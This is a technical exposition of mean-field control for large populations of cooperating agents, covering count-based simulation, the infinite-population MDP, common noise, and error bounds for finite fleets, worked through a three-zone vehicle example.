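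Counting saves time only when N is large compared with the number of states and actions. The taxi fleet in Nguyen and colleagues' paper has about 8,000 taxis in 81 zones, and a driver can stay or drive to any other zone. With 81 actions, |X|²|U| is about 530,000, so filling in every entry would take far more work than simulating each taxi. But most entries are zero, and the program can skip them. If a taxi that sets off for another zone always arrives there, only the drivers who stay need a second draw. The two stages then take about 13,000 binomial draws, compared with up to 16,000 random choices for the individual taxis. Counting would therefore save little time here, but with eight million taxis it would be about a thousand times faster.

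### What the counts leave out

The tables record how many agents made each move, but not which ones. In the example, two vehicles drive from zone 1 to zone 2, where two others have stayed. Suppose two of these four then drive to zone 1. The tables are the same whether those two are the ones that came from zone 1, the ones that had stayed in zone 2, or one of each. All four vehicles face the same probabilities, so each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to leave, and the chance that both newcomers return is 1/6.

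Nguyen and colleagues derive the probability of any one agent's path from the tables. For a path through states x₁, x₂, … with actions u₁, u₂, …, it is

n₁(x₁)/N × Π_t n_t(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1})/n_t(x_t)

The probability that a given vehicle went from zone 1 to zone 2 and back is 6/10 × 2/6 × 2/4 = 0.1. The algorithm uses such fractions to compute the reward a typical agent can expect from each state and action without simulating individual paths.

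The same reasoning extends to groups of runs. Zhang and colleagues show how to draw the tables for a random subset of the runs by sampling without replacement from the tables for all of them. They use this to find the exact run at which a learning algorithm would have updated its policy. Their program splits the batch in half, checks whether the update falls in the first half, and repeats the process on the half that contains it. For a million runs, this takes at most 20 splits.

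Such methods recover paths with the right probabilities, but they can't recover what a specific vehicle did. This matters if the rules or rewards depend on an agent's history, for example if drivers must rest after eight hours or the planner wants to limit differences in their earnings. The state must then include the hours driven or the money earned, just as it would include a low battery.

The missing information is a bigger problem for someone who has only the histograms and wants to estimate how agents move. Carrizo Vergara and colleagues study vote transfer in the 2021 Chilean presidential election, where the published totals for each round don't show who switched. The probability of the observed totals is a sum over all the tables of movements that fit them. There were 25 such tables for ten vehicles in three zones, but with about a hundred categories in each round the calculation takes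 too much time and memory, so the researchers use approximations. One treats the counts as normally distributed with the correct mean and covariance.

Covariances over time can be informative even when the averages are not. If a fleet has reached a steady state, the expected histogram is the same whether the vehicles move quickly or slowly. But if they move slowly, an unusually full zone stays full for longer, so the counts at successive times are more strongly correlated.

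### Agents that don't all act at once

The update described so far moves every agent at the same time. In continuous-time models, agents change state one after another at random moments. Simulating each change separately is exact but slow, so many programs, especially in epidemiology, use a fixed time step Δt and draw the number of changes in each step from binomial distributions.

Aguilar, Ramasco and Toral (2023), in *Biased versus unbiased numerical methods for stochastic simulations*, show that this can give badly wrong results. They simulated 1,000 agents that switch back and forth between two states at rate 1. Time steps of 0.1 and 1 gave good results, but at 3 and 10 the counts swung widely from one step to the next. The method lets each agent switch at most once per step. With Δt = 3, an agent switches at least once with probability 0.95, so the program moves almost every agent to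 the other state. In the true process, many agents would have switched back by then, so the probability of ending in the other state is just under 0.5.

Because the rates in this example are constant, binomial draws with that correct probability would be exact. They become approximate if the rates depend on the histogram, which changes during the step. Aguilar and colleagues find that the error is then roughly proportional to Δt for small steps. They conclude that binomial draws are more efficient for rough estimates, while exact simulation is more efficient when high precision matters.

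Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the spread of a new technology through a social network with a model that updates one agent at a time. At each step, the model picks an agent uniformly at random and draws its next state. The probability of a move from x to y is μ(x) p(y|x, μ), because the chosen agent is in state x with probability μ(x). (Krishnamurthy's printed formula has 1/N in place of μ(x), which doesn't match this rule.) For the ten vehicles, the next move is from zone 1 to zone 2 with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the expected share in zone 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.577.

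Ten such updates differ from one step in which all ten vehicles move, because some vehicles get several turns and each has a 35% chance of getting none. In large populations, the distribution still follows a nearly deterministic path. Krishnamurthy bounds the probability that it strays from this path by more than a fixed amount. The bound falls exponentially with N when the number of updates is proportional to N.

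*Simulating Population Protocols in Sub-Constant Time per Interaction* (2020) studies populations of anonymous agents that interact in pairs. A program can simulate these populations, too, by storing the number of agents in each state instead of the individual agents. To pick a random agent, it picks a state with probability proportional to its count. If it stores the counts in a tree, each pick or update takes time proportional to the logarithm of the number of states, regardless of the number of agents.

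In some systems, a batch of B agents acts at each step, with B between one and all N. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Yang, 2026) develops a framework for these systems called Temporal Mean Field. It departs from a well-known 2018 method by Yaodong Yang and others, in which each agent summarises its neighbours by their mean action. If each action is a vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the mean action gives the share of neighbours taking each action. When only four of ten vehicles act, the other six have no action to include in the mean.

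Yang uses the distribution of states rather than the mean action, because every agent is in some state whether or not it acts. The size of this distribution doesn't grow with N, and for exchangeable agents the distribution is enough to determine each agent's transition probabilities and expected reward. Yang argues that reusing each idle agent's last action to compute the mean action would cause a bias that doesn't vanish as N grows. Treating "idle" as an action would keep the mean action defined, but the mean would then change with the schedule even if the policy stayed the same.

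Even when everyone acts, the state distribution μ has an advantage over the mean action because it records where the agents are. The mean action is the same whether ten waiting vehicles are in one zone or in different zones. The 2018 method gets the agents' positions from a separate global state, which in Yang's setting lists every agent's state and so grows with N. But μ and the policy give only the expected action shares, so μ alone isn't enough when the realised shares matter, as at the robots' crowded edge.

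In Yang's framework, active agents follow the policy, and idle ones move with their own probabilities p₀. The expected next distribution is

μ′(y) = Σₓ μ(x) [ (B/N) Σᵤ π(u|x, μ) p(y|x, u, μ) + (1 − B/N) p₀(y|x, μ) ]

If four of the ten vehicles act and the other six stay where they are, the expected histogram is 0.4 × (3.7, 3.9, 2.4) + 0.6 × (6, 3, 1) = (5.08, 3.36, 1.56). An exact simulation first draws how many of the four active vehicles are in each zone, then makes separate multinomial draws for active and idle vehicles.

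The formula applies the same fraction B/N in every state, which is right if the active agents are a random sample, but often they are not. In one of Yang's experiments, agents queue at servers and can choose again only after their service ends. A model of such a system has to record in each agent's state whether the agent is free to act.

Yang also tested a simpler game in which 100 agents choose among five resources that become less valuable as they fill up. The agents chose in batches of between 1 and 100, and the trained policy earned between 1.109 and 1.158 per agent at every batch size. The best possible split would earn about 1.17. A short-sighted rule that picks the resource with the highest current reward earned 1.107 when agents chose one at a time, because each could see where the earlier ones had gone. When all 100 chose at once under this rule, they picked the same resource and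 earned 0.5.

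## The infinite-population model: a decision problem over distributions

As a fleet grows, the share of vehicles in each zone fluctuates less and less around its expected value. With infinitely many agents the fluctuations vanish and only the expected shares remain, so the random draws give way to a deterministic update:

μ′(y) = Σₓ μ(x) Σᵤ π(u|x, μ) p(y|x, u, μ)

A share μ(x) of the population is in state x. A fraction π(u|x, μ) of these agents takes action u, and a fraction p(y|x, u, μ) of those moves to y. In a finite population, π and p are only the probabilities of what each agent does. The population operator, written Φ below, maps today's distribution and policy to tomorrow's expected distribution.

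### Following the three-zone fleet

The first step takes the fleet from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to the expected shares (0.37, 0.39, 0.24). The second step starts from these shares, so zone 1's share becomes 0.37 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.287. Continuing in this way gives the following path:

| Step | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
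| 2 | 0.287 | 0.417 | 0.296 |
| Long run | 0.238 | 0.429 | 0.333 |

In the long run, arrivals and departures balance in every zone. The distribution then stays the same, although individual vehicles keep moving.

A fleet of ten has the same expected shares at every step because the vehicles' probabilities don't depend on μ. When the probabilities do depend on μ, a finite fleet's expected shares can differ from the deterministic path, as they did for the six robots at the crowded edge.

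The shrinking fluctuations justify the approximation only for one step from a known histogram. The second step starts from a histogram that is already slightly off, and this error must stay small in later steps. Carmona and Laurière give a precise convergence result, based on *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls* (Motte and Pham, 2019). They use the same random draws in both the finite and infinite models, so a given vehicle faces the same randomness in each. As N grows, that vehicle's state at any given time converges with probability 1 to its state in the infinite model, and the empirical distribution converges to the mean field. If the reward function is bounded and continuous, the expected discounted reward converges too. *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* (2022) studies the rate of convergence.

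The result assumes that, for almost every random draw, an agent's next state changes continuously with its current state and the distribution. A vehicle that jumps between zones satisfies this assumption as long as its transition probabilities vary continuously with μ. For example, suppose the vehicle draws a number between 0 and 1 and moves to zone 1 if the number is below some probability. A tiny change in that probability changes the vehicle's move only if the number lies almost exactly at the cutoff.

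In the infinite-population limit, other agents affect an agent only through the mean field μ, and no single agent's randomness can change μ. The agents in any fixed, finite group therefore become independent given μ, a property called propagation of chaos.

### The mean-field MDP

A planner who controls the infinite population faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is a distribution:

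| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| State | A distribution μ over the agents' states X |
| Action | A decision rule h, where h(u\|x) is the probability that an agent in state x takes action u |
| Next state | μ′ = Φ(μ, h) |
| Reward | R(μ, h) = Σₓ Σᵤ μ(x) h(u\|x) r(x, u, μ), the population's average |
| Discount factor | γ |

A policy for this MDP picks a rule h for every distribution μ, which amounts to choosing π(u|x, μ). The value of the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation

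V(μ) = max over h of { R(μ, h) + γ V(Φ(μ, h)) }

For example, suppose the planner can choose the fraction q of zone 1's vehicles that wait at the taxi rank while the rest cruise, and the other zones keep their usual rule. From (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the next distribution is

(0.19 + 0.36q, 0.51 − 0.24q, 0.30 − 0.12q)

With q = 0.5 this is (0.37, 0.39, 0.24), as before. To spread the fleet as evenly as possible after one step, with unevenness measured by the sum of squared deviations from one third, a planner should choose q ≈ 0.45. A planner with a longer horizon would also consider where each q leaves the fleet for later steps, and the term γV accounts for this.

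The planner's action can also be a single joint distribution Q(x, u), the share of the population that is in state x and takes action u. For each state x, these shares must add up to μ(x) over all actions, since the planner can't choose where the agents already are. With q = 0.5, for instance, Q assigns 0.3 to waiting in zone 1 and 0.3 to cruising there. Bäuerle notes that choosing Q is equivalent to choosing h, because h(u|x) = Q(x, u)/μ(x) wherever μ(x) is positive.

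In a finite population, every entry of Q must be a multiple of 1/N. In the infinite model, any split is possible, and the agents achieve it exactly by all following the same random rule. Two agents who each flip a fair coin to choose between two corners of the triangle might both head for the same one, but an infinite group doing this splits exactly in half.

When the agents' states and actions form compact sets and the rewards and transitions are continuous, Bäuerle proves that the Bellman equation has exactly one continuous bounded solution and that some optimal policy always picks the same rule for the same μ. Carmona and Laurière show that repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation converges to the solution from any reasonable first guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to reduce it to below 1% of its initial value.

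The link to finite populations goes back at least to Gast and colleagues, who proved that the best achievable values converge as N grows when agents have finitely many states. Their 2010 paper also shortens the time steps, which gives a limit in continuous time. Motte and Pham let each agent decide based on its own history, and add an extra source of randomness so that agents with the same history can act differently. Bäuerle starts from the exact histogram problem for N agents and lets N grow. If the starting histograms converge to μ, the best achievable value converges to V(μ), and the optimal policy of the infinite model can be turned into N-agent policies whose values also converge to V(μ).

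### From a finite list to a continuum

A finite fleet has finitely many possible histograms, but in the infinite model of the three-zone fleet, the state can be any point of the triangle μ(1) + μ(2) + μ(3) = 1 with no negative shares. One of Bäuerle's examples puts 1/π of the population in one state, which is impossible in a finite population because 1/π is irrational.

So a problem whose agents have only three states becomes one with a continuous state, described by two numbers. In general, the state takes |X| − 1 numbers, so the cybersecurity model needs three. The planner's choices are usually continuous too. In the cybersecurity model, the planner picks the best four probabilities from a four-dimensional cube.

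Carmona, Laurière and Tan (2019), in *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, point out that table-based learning doesn't apply directly to such a problem, even if each agent has only a few states. A learner must either divide the set of distributions into cells or represent V by a function such as a neural network. The size of the problem no longer depends on N, but the number of agent states matters as much as before because each additional state adds a dimension.

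### Shocks that many agents share

Everything so far relies on the agents' individual randomness averaging out, which doesn't happen when the same random event affects all of them. Suppose that a storm stalls every vehicle in the city with probability one half at each step. Even with infinitely many vehicles, the distribution that follows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is then random. It is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) again if the storm comes and (0.37, 0.39, 0.24) if it doesn't.

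In *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of noise for a method that assigns vehicles to destinations. With individual noise, each agent has an independent draw. With local noise, all agents in the same state that take the same action share a draw. With global noise, the whole population shares one draw.

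The distribution that noise is drawn from can differ from the distribution of noise that the agents actually receive. If two agents in the same state each toss a coin, they may get one head and one tail, or two heads. In an infinite group with individual noise, half get heads and half get tails, so the two distributions coincide. If the group shares a single toss, all get heads or all get tails, so the distributions differ however large the group is.

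The stalled fleet example shows how much the kind of noise matters. In each case, a vehicle stalls with probability one half, and zone 1's expected next share is 0.485. Under individual noise, each vehicle breaks down independently. Under local noise, each zone has its own storm, ignoring the difference between waiting and cruising. Under global noise, one storm covers the whole city. The table gives the standard deviation of zone 1's next share.

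| Noise | 10 vehicles | 1,000 vehicles | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Local | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Global | 0.154 | 0.115 | 0.115 |

Local storms cause larger swings here than a citywide storm does. A citywide storm stops vehicles from both entering and leaving zone 1, and the two effects partly cancel. With separate storms, zone 1 can lose half its vehicles while none arrive from elsewhere.

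Local noise persists in this example because large shares of the fleet are in the same zone. If agents are spread over a continuum of states, so that no two share a draw, local noise can average out like individual noise. Pezzetti and colleagues describe a mathematical construction in which it averages out exactly, while the draws remain random for any state that holds a positive share of the population.

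Noise that remains in the limit is called common noise, and most authors use the term for global noise. Carmona and colleagues consider it important for applications, citing models of energy management and financial crises. In the cybersecurity model, the common noise is the intensity of attacks, which rises or falls for all computers together.

If Z is the common shock, the population operator becomes Φ(μ, h, Z), and the Bellman equation needs an expectation over Z:

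V(μ) = max over h of { R(μ, h) + γ E[ V(Φ(μ, h, Z)) ] }

The expectation has to stay outside V. After two steps with citywide storms, the fleet's distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with probability 1/4, (0.37, 0.39, 0.24) with probability 1/2 and (0.287, 0.417, 0.296) with probability 1/4. Zone 1's average share is 0.407, but it doesn't have that share in any of the three cases, so a planner who worked with the average would prepare for a distribution that can't occur.

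The mean field is therefore the conditional distribution of one agent's state given all the common shocks so far. Vehicles are independent given the storms but correlated otherwise, because finding one vehicle still in its starting zone makes it more likely that the others are too.

### What one agent's state leaves out

The next distribution depends only on the current one, the rule and the new shock, so the problem is Markov in μ, though generally not in a single agent's state. Carmona and Laurière warn that even a policy they call "Markov" doesn't make an agent's sequence of states a Markov process.

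Suppose crowding slows the vehicles in zone 2, and an observer who can't see the fleet finds one vehicle there after the first step. If it came from zone 1, there was no storm, so zone 2's share has risen from 0.3 to 0.39. If it was already in zone 2, there was a storm with probability 0.625, and zone 2 is probably less crowded. The vehicle's previous zone therefore helps predict its next move, so its current zone is not a sufficient state. If the observer also knows μ, the previous zone doesn't improve the prediction.

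Without common noise, the starting distribution and the policy determine μ at every later step. A single vehicle's zone then follows a Markov chain whose transition probabilities change as the zones fill or empty.

If μ affects neither rewards nor transitions and there is no common noise, the planner can ignore it. Bäuerle shows that the value is then V(μ) = Σₓ μ(x) v(x), where v(x) is the optimal value for a single agent starting in state x. Each agent can follow the optimal single-agent policy. The mean-field MDP is worth the extra difficulty only if agents affect each other or the reward depends on their distribution.

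### Who randomises, and who remembers

In the 2019 paper, Carmona and colleagues study deterministic rules, which prescribe one action for each state and distribution. Under such a rule, zone 1's vehicles either all wait or all cruise, so the planner who wants an even spread must choose between q = 0 and q = 1. The better choice, q = 0, leaves the vehicles about four times as unevenly spread as q = 0.45 does.

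In their monograph, Carmona and Laurière let each agent draw its own action from the rule and let the planner draw the rule itself at random. They call the planner's draw common randomisation. If each vehicle in zone 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to wait, the zone's next share is 0.37. If the planner tosses one coin for all of them, the share is either 0.55 or 0.19. The average is still 0.37, but the randomness from the planner's toss remains in the infinite-population limit, as does the randomness from a storm.

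Common randomisation is mainly useful for learning. Without common noise, a fixed policy takes the population along a single path of distributions, so the learner never observes what happens off that path. Choosing rules at random leads the population to other distributions. Carmona and Laurière prove that, under the same kind of continuity and compactness conditions as before, some optimal policy does not use common randomisation, so it is unnecessary once the model is known. Agents may still need to randomise their own actions.

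The monograph also compares two kinds of policy that use different information. A closed-loop policy uses an agent's current state, the current distribution and the planner's current random draw. An open-loop policy can use the whole history of private and common shocks and of the planner's earlier random draws, but not future draws. (Engineers often use "open-loop" more narrowly, for a plan fixed in advance.) Carmona and Laurière prove that for every open-loop policy there is a closed-loop policy with the same value, and vice versa, so remembering the history gives no advantage.

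The proof uses common randomisation to replace memory. Suppose the fleet starts from its long-run distribution (0.238, 0.429, 0.333), which a storm doesn't change. Under an open-loop policy, zone 1's vehicles might wait if there was a storm in the last step and cruise otherwise. A closed-loop policy can't copy this rule, because the planner can't tell from the current distribution whether there was a storm. But the planner can toss a fair coin and tell all of them to wait or all of them to cruise. Each combination of μ and Q then has the same probability as before, so the expected reward is the same. Carmona and Laurière repeat this replacement at every step, with the appropriate probabilities in place of a fair coin. The new policy doesn't reproduce the old one's sequence of events, but the discounted total depends only on what happens at each step separately.

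Without common noise, the planner can compute the whole path of μ beforehand. Each agent then needs to know only its own state and the rule for each time, so nobody has to measure the distribution. If there is common noise, such as storms, the agents also need to observe either μ or the noise itself.

### When planning reduces to one static choice

Solving the Bellman equation over a continuous set is hard, but Bäuerle finds a case in which it isn't necessary. Suppose the reward depends only on the distribution, so that R(μ, h) = R(μ), and the planner cares about the average reward per step in the long run. If agents move independently of each other and there is no common noise, the problem splits into two parts:

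1. Find the distribution μ* with the highest R(μ), without considering how to get there.
2. Find a rule that keeps the population at μ* once it is there and brings it towards μ* from any other distribution.

If such a rule exists, using it at every step is optimal, because its rewards converge to R(μ*) and no policy can average more than that. Finding such a rule is a familiar task in statistics, where Markov chain Monte Carlo methods construct random movements with a given long-run distribution.

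In Bäuerle's example, agents occupy a three-by-three grid of nodes, and the reward is the average distance between two randomly chosen agents. Nodes one, two, three and four edges apart have distances of 1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2. The best distribution has 7/37 of the agents at each corner, 2/37 at the middle of each side and 1/37 in the centre. Its average distance is 1.276, compared with 1.225 for an even spread over all nine nodes and 1.25 for an equal split among the four corners.

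If agents always reach the neighbouring node they choose, the following rule keeps them in this distribution. An agent at a corner stays with probability 6/7 and moves to each neighbour with probability 1/14. From the middle of a side, it moves to each of the two corners with probability 1/4 and to the centre with probability 1/8, and otherwise it stays. From the centre, it moves to each of its four neighbours with probability 1/4. In every step, the same share of the population crosses an edge in one direction as in the other. An agent needs to know only where it is, so the agents don't have to communicate. If several distributions were equally good, the agents would have to coordinate, since they might otherwise aim for different ones.

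The long-run average ignores how long the population takes to spread out. This is acceptable if the discount factor γ is close to 1. Bäuerle proves that the rule is then nearly optimal for a large finite population too, but doesn't say how large N or γ must be. With heavier discounting, the early steps matter more, and a rule that separates the agents faster could be better.

The reduction can also work when agents affect each other's movements, provided these effects are weak enough. Bäuerle's condition adds up how strongly an agent's next state depends on the distribution, on its own current state and, through the rule, on its action. If the total is below 1, the population approaches μ* even though the transition probabilities change along the way.

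Common noise generally lowers the best achievable average, because shocks keep pushing the population away from μ*. Bäuerle solves a case in which a common shock changes how reliably agents reach the nodes they choose. If every node is connected to every other, the planner can again find one best target distribution by static optimisation. All agents then draw their intended next node from this distribution, regardless of their current node.

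## How large the error is for N agents

A fleet of N agents doesn't follow the infinite model's path exactly. Each step adds randomness, and the dynamics shrink or magnify the errors from earlier steps. A short calculation bounds both effects for any N.

The error at step t is the ℓ1 distance between μ_t, the empirical distribution of the N agents, and m_t, the mean field. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares in each state. It ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of agents that would have to change state to turn one distribution into the other. μ_t and m_t start from the same distribution and follow the same policy.

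### The error in the distribution

Take a fleet with a known distribution μ, and let Φ(y) be the expected share in state y after one step. If the agents move independently given μ, the covariance formula for the multinomial update gives the variance of the actual share:

(1/N) Σₓ μ(x) pₓ(y)(1 − pₓ(y)) ≤ Φ(y)/N

The average absolute deviation of a random number is never larger than its standard deviation, so the expected absolute error in state y is at most √(Φ(y)/N). Adding up the states gives

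expected ℓ1 error after one step ≤ Σ_y √(Φ(y)/N) ≤ √(|X|/N)

The last inequality holds because the sum of square roots is largest when all states have the same share, 1/|X|.

For the three-zone fleet, this bound is 0.55 with 10 vehicles and 0.055 with 1,000. The exact expected distance for 10 vehicles starting from (6, 3, 1) is 0.34, which is fairly close to the bound. For the fleet of 8,000 taxis in 81 zones, the bound is 0.10.

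After the first step, the fleet and the infinite model start from different distributions. The triangle inequality splits their next distance in two:

‖μ_{t+1} − m_{t+1}‖ ≤ ‖μ_{t+1} − Φ(μ_t)‖ + ‖Φ(μ_t) − Φ(m_t)‖

The first term is the new randomness, which is at most √(|X|/N) on average. The second is the old error after one more step of the dynamics. If L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the population operator can stretch the distance between two distributions, the expected error e(t) satisfies

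e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + √(|X|/N), with e(0) = 0

When the transition probabilities don't depend on μ, L is half the largest ℓ1 distance between two rows of the transition table. In the three-zone table, the rows for zones 1 and 3 differ by 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8, and no other pair differs by more, so L = 0.4. Each step therefore removes at least 60% of the old error. The errors don't build up over time, because e(t) never exceeds 0.55/(1 − 0.4) = 0.91 for ten vehicles, or 0.091 for a thousand. With crowding, or with a policy that reacts to μ, L also includes these reactions and can exceed 1.

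### The error in the value

Suppose the population's average reward R(μ) differs between any two distributions by at most L_R times their ℓ1 distance. Then the fleet's expected discounted reward differs from the infinite model's by at most L_R Σ_t γᵗ e(t).

To add this up, follow the randomness that enters at a single step s. It contributes at most √(|X|/N) at that step, L times as much at the next step, L² times as much at the one after, and so on. With discounting, its total contribution is γˢ √(|X|/N)/(1 − γL), provided that γL is below 1. Summing over s = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives

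value gap ≤ L_R √(|X|/N) × γ/((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

With γ = 0.9 and L = 0.4, the last factor is about 14. If each vehicle's reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on its own state and action, then L_R = 1. The bound is then 7.7 for ten vehicles and 0.77 for a thousand, compared with a maximum total reward of 10. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires about 59,000 vehicles.

The true gap for such rewards is zero, even with ten vehicles, because this fleet's expected shares match the infinite model exactly. The bound has to cover every reward function with the same L_R, including those for which the gap is not zero.

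Multiplying the bound by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives the bound for the long-run average reward per step, L_R √(|X|/N)/(1 − L), which is finite only if L is below 1. Discounting allows a somewhat larger L because it gives less weight to late steps, when errors have had time to grow.

The derivation also works with common noise if the infinite model receives the same shocks as the fleet and the constant L holds for every possible shock. Given the shocks, the agents still move independently, so the new randomness at each step has the same bound.

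### Distributions, values and optimal values

Three claims about large populations are easy to confuse. The first is that the empirical distribution stays close to the mean field under a given policy. The second is that a given policy earns nearly the same reward in the N-agent and mean-field models. The third is that the best achievable values in the two models are nearly the same.

In the example with ten vehicles, the distributions differ noticeably but the values agree exactly. If the reward jumps when a share crosses some threshold, the values can also differ noticeably even though the distributions are close.

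If a policy's N-agent and mean-field values differ by at most Δ for every policy under consideration, the optimal values also differ by at most Δ. Convergence for each policy separately doesn't guarantee that the optimal values converge, because the population size needed for a small gap may vary by policy, and no single N may be large enough for all of them. The convergence result in Carmona and Laurière's monograph covers one policy at a time and gives no rate.

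Such a bound Δ also limits how much a real fleet loses by using the policy that is optimal in the infinite model, which is usually what a planner wants to know. The fleet earns at most Δ less with this policy than the infinite model predicts, and no other policy can earn more than Δ above the infinite model's optimum. The loss is therefore at most 2Δ.

Similar optimal values alone don't guarantee a small loss. Consider a rule that follows the best plan while the distribution exactly matches the prediction, and otherwise parks every vehicle permanently. In an infinite population without common noise, this rule is optimal from the planned starting point because the prediction is always right. With only ten vehicles, the rule would almost certainly park them all within a few steps. To exclude such rules, a theorem can require that policies vary smoothly with μ, or that the policy be optimal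 from every starting distribution.

### The published bounds

Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, prove a bound that holds for all sufficiently smooth policies at once. Their agents have finitely many states and actions, and the rewards and transitions can depend on the distribution of actions as well as on μ. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

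- Rewards have a fixed upper limit on their size and are Lipschitz in the two distributions.
- An agent's transition probabilities change by at most L_P times the change in the two distributions.
- Every policy's action probabilities change by at most L_Π times the change in μ.
- The discount factor satisfies γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1.

Under these assumptions, every policy's value for N agents is within C/√N of its value in the infinite model. The constant C depends on the assumptions' constants and on γ, and grows with the numbers of states and actions like √|X| + √|U|.

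The proof resembles the derivation above, with (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) in place of L. It also needs terms for the difference between the actions agents take and the policy's probabilities, and these terms introduce √|U|.

The condition on γ is restrictive because the product can never be less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the product must be below 1.11, so L_P must be below 0.056 for a policy that ignores μ. Moving a tenth of the fleet from one zone to another could then shift at most about 0.6 percentage points of a vehicle's probability between destinations. With γ = 0.99, the limit on L_P is about 0.005, which allows almost no congestion. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and a direct estimate of L can be much lower than the product. For the three-zone fleet, the product is 1 and L is 0.4.

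The constants are also large. For the three-zone fleet with rewards between −1 and 1, C is about 734, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 54 million vehicles instead of 59,000. The theorem is useful for its rate and the range of models it covers, but not for deciding whether a particular fleet is big enough.

Gu and colleagues also show that, for any ε₁ > 0, a policy within ε₂ of the best in the infinite model is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the best for N agents when N is large enough. "Best" here means best among shared policies that satisfy the smoothness assumption. A corollary bounds the difference between the two optimal values by a multiple of 1/√N, but assumes that both problems have optimal policies that are smooth in μ. This assumption is about the solution rather than the model, and it is hard to check in advance. It may well fail, because an optimal policy can switch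 abruptly from one action to another as a zone fills up.

*On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound of the same order for a uniform population, (√|X| + √|U|)/√N, and also covers populations with several classes of agents. Mondal and colleagues get smaller constants by using a different inequality for the random draws. They had also found an error in an earlier version of Gu and colleagues' result, which Gu and colleagues corrected in their final version.

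Motte and Pham, in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process*, prove a rate for problems with common noise in which agents may follow different rules. The optimal values of the N-agent and infinite models differ by at most O(M_N^a), where M_N is the expected distance between a distribution and a random sample of N draws from it, and a is an exponent between 0 and 1. They also convert any policy within ε of optimal in the infinite model into N-agent policies within ε + O(M_N^a) of optimal.

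The basic recursion helps to explain the exponent. If γL is above 1, the sum of the discounted errors diverges, but the true distance between two distributions cannot exceed 2. An initial error of size ε grows like Lᵗε until it reaches that limit, and by then discounting has reduced the weight of the remaining steps to roughly ε^a, with a = ln(1/γ)/ln L. For γ = 0.9 and L = 1.5, a is about 0.26, so the bound shrinks only like N^(−0.13). Halving it takes about 200 times as many agents, compared with four times when γL is below 1.

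*Infinite Horizon Average Cost Optimality Criteria for Mean-Field Control* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2024) compares the infinite model with a more demanding benchmark, an N-agent problem in which every agent sees all the others' states and past actions and can have its own rule. The paper proves that the optimal long-run average cost for N agents converges to that of the infinite population as N grows, assuming compact state and action spaces, Lipschitz costs and transitions, and a sufficiently small Lipschitz constant for the transitions.

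A separate theorem shows that agents can all use a single policy from the infinite model and still come close to the N-agent optimum. The planner chooses a discount factor close enough to 1, solves the discounted infinite problem and gives every agent the resulting policy. For any ε > 0, this policy's average cost is within ε of the optimum once N is large enough. The proof relies on continuity and compactness and gives no rate, so a planner can't use it to work out how large N must be.

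In Bayraktar and Kara's version, each agent applies the policy to the current empirical distribution. They expect a similar analysis to show that agents who can compute the infinite model's distribution could use that instead and still be nearly optimal.

### Continuous states

A bound with √|X| is useless if the agents' states are continuous, such as positions and speeds. The ℓ1 distance is too strict for such states, since it treats two vehicles a metre apart as being in entirely different places. Theorems for continuous states use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance agents would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

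This distance shrinks more slowly when the state has more coordinates, because it takes more points to fill the space. Suppose the mean field spreads drones evenly over a one-kilometre cube. Balls with a radius of 49 metres around each of 1,000 drones would together fill at most half the cube, so wherever the drones are, at least half of the even distribution is more than 49 metres from the nearest one. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least about 25 metres.

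To make this error ten times smaller, the balls' radius has to be ten times smaller, which takes a thousand times as many drones. In d dimensions, it takes 10ᵈ times as many, so the error can't shrink faster than N^(−1/d). If the state includes each drone's velocity as well as its position, d is 6 and it takes a million times as many drones. With a single coordinate, the error under random sampling shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√N, so a hundred times as many drones are enough.

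The slow rate is a worst case over all smooth rewards. If the reward depends only on the drones' average altitude, the sampling error shrinks like 1/√N, as for any ordinary average, however many coordinates each drone has. A planner who knows which averages the reward depends on can therefore expect a much smaller error than the general theorem guarantees.

Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2022), in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality*, deal with continuous states by dividing the space into cells and treating all agents in a cell alike. Let K_f be the Lipschitz constant of an agent's next state and K_c that of the cost. If 2K_fγ is below 1, planning with cells of diameter at most δ raises the expected discounted cost by at most

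4K_c δ/((1 − γ)²(1 − 2γK_f))

This holds for any number of agents. The finer the cells, the smaller the loss, but the number of possible histograms rises quickly.

For an infinite population, they also consider a planner who can observe only the distribution of n randomly chosen agents. The loss is then at most a constant times δ + M_n, where M_n is the largest expected distance between a distribution on the cells and a sample of n agents from it. Sample size matters here in the same way that population size does elsewhere in this section.

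If the planner can observe the whole distribution, rounding it to the nearest histogram of n agents is more accurate than sampling n agents at random. With three zones and n = 10, the nearest histogram is at most 0.13 away in ℓ1 distance, while a random sample of ten from the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is off by 0.30 on average. Bayraktar and colleagues also note that the rounded model is simpler to build, because each common shock leads to only one next state. Sampling, however, needs less information when the policy is in use.

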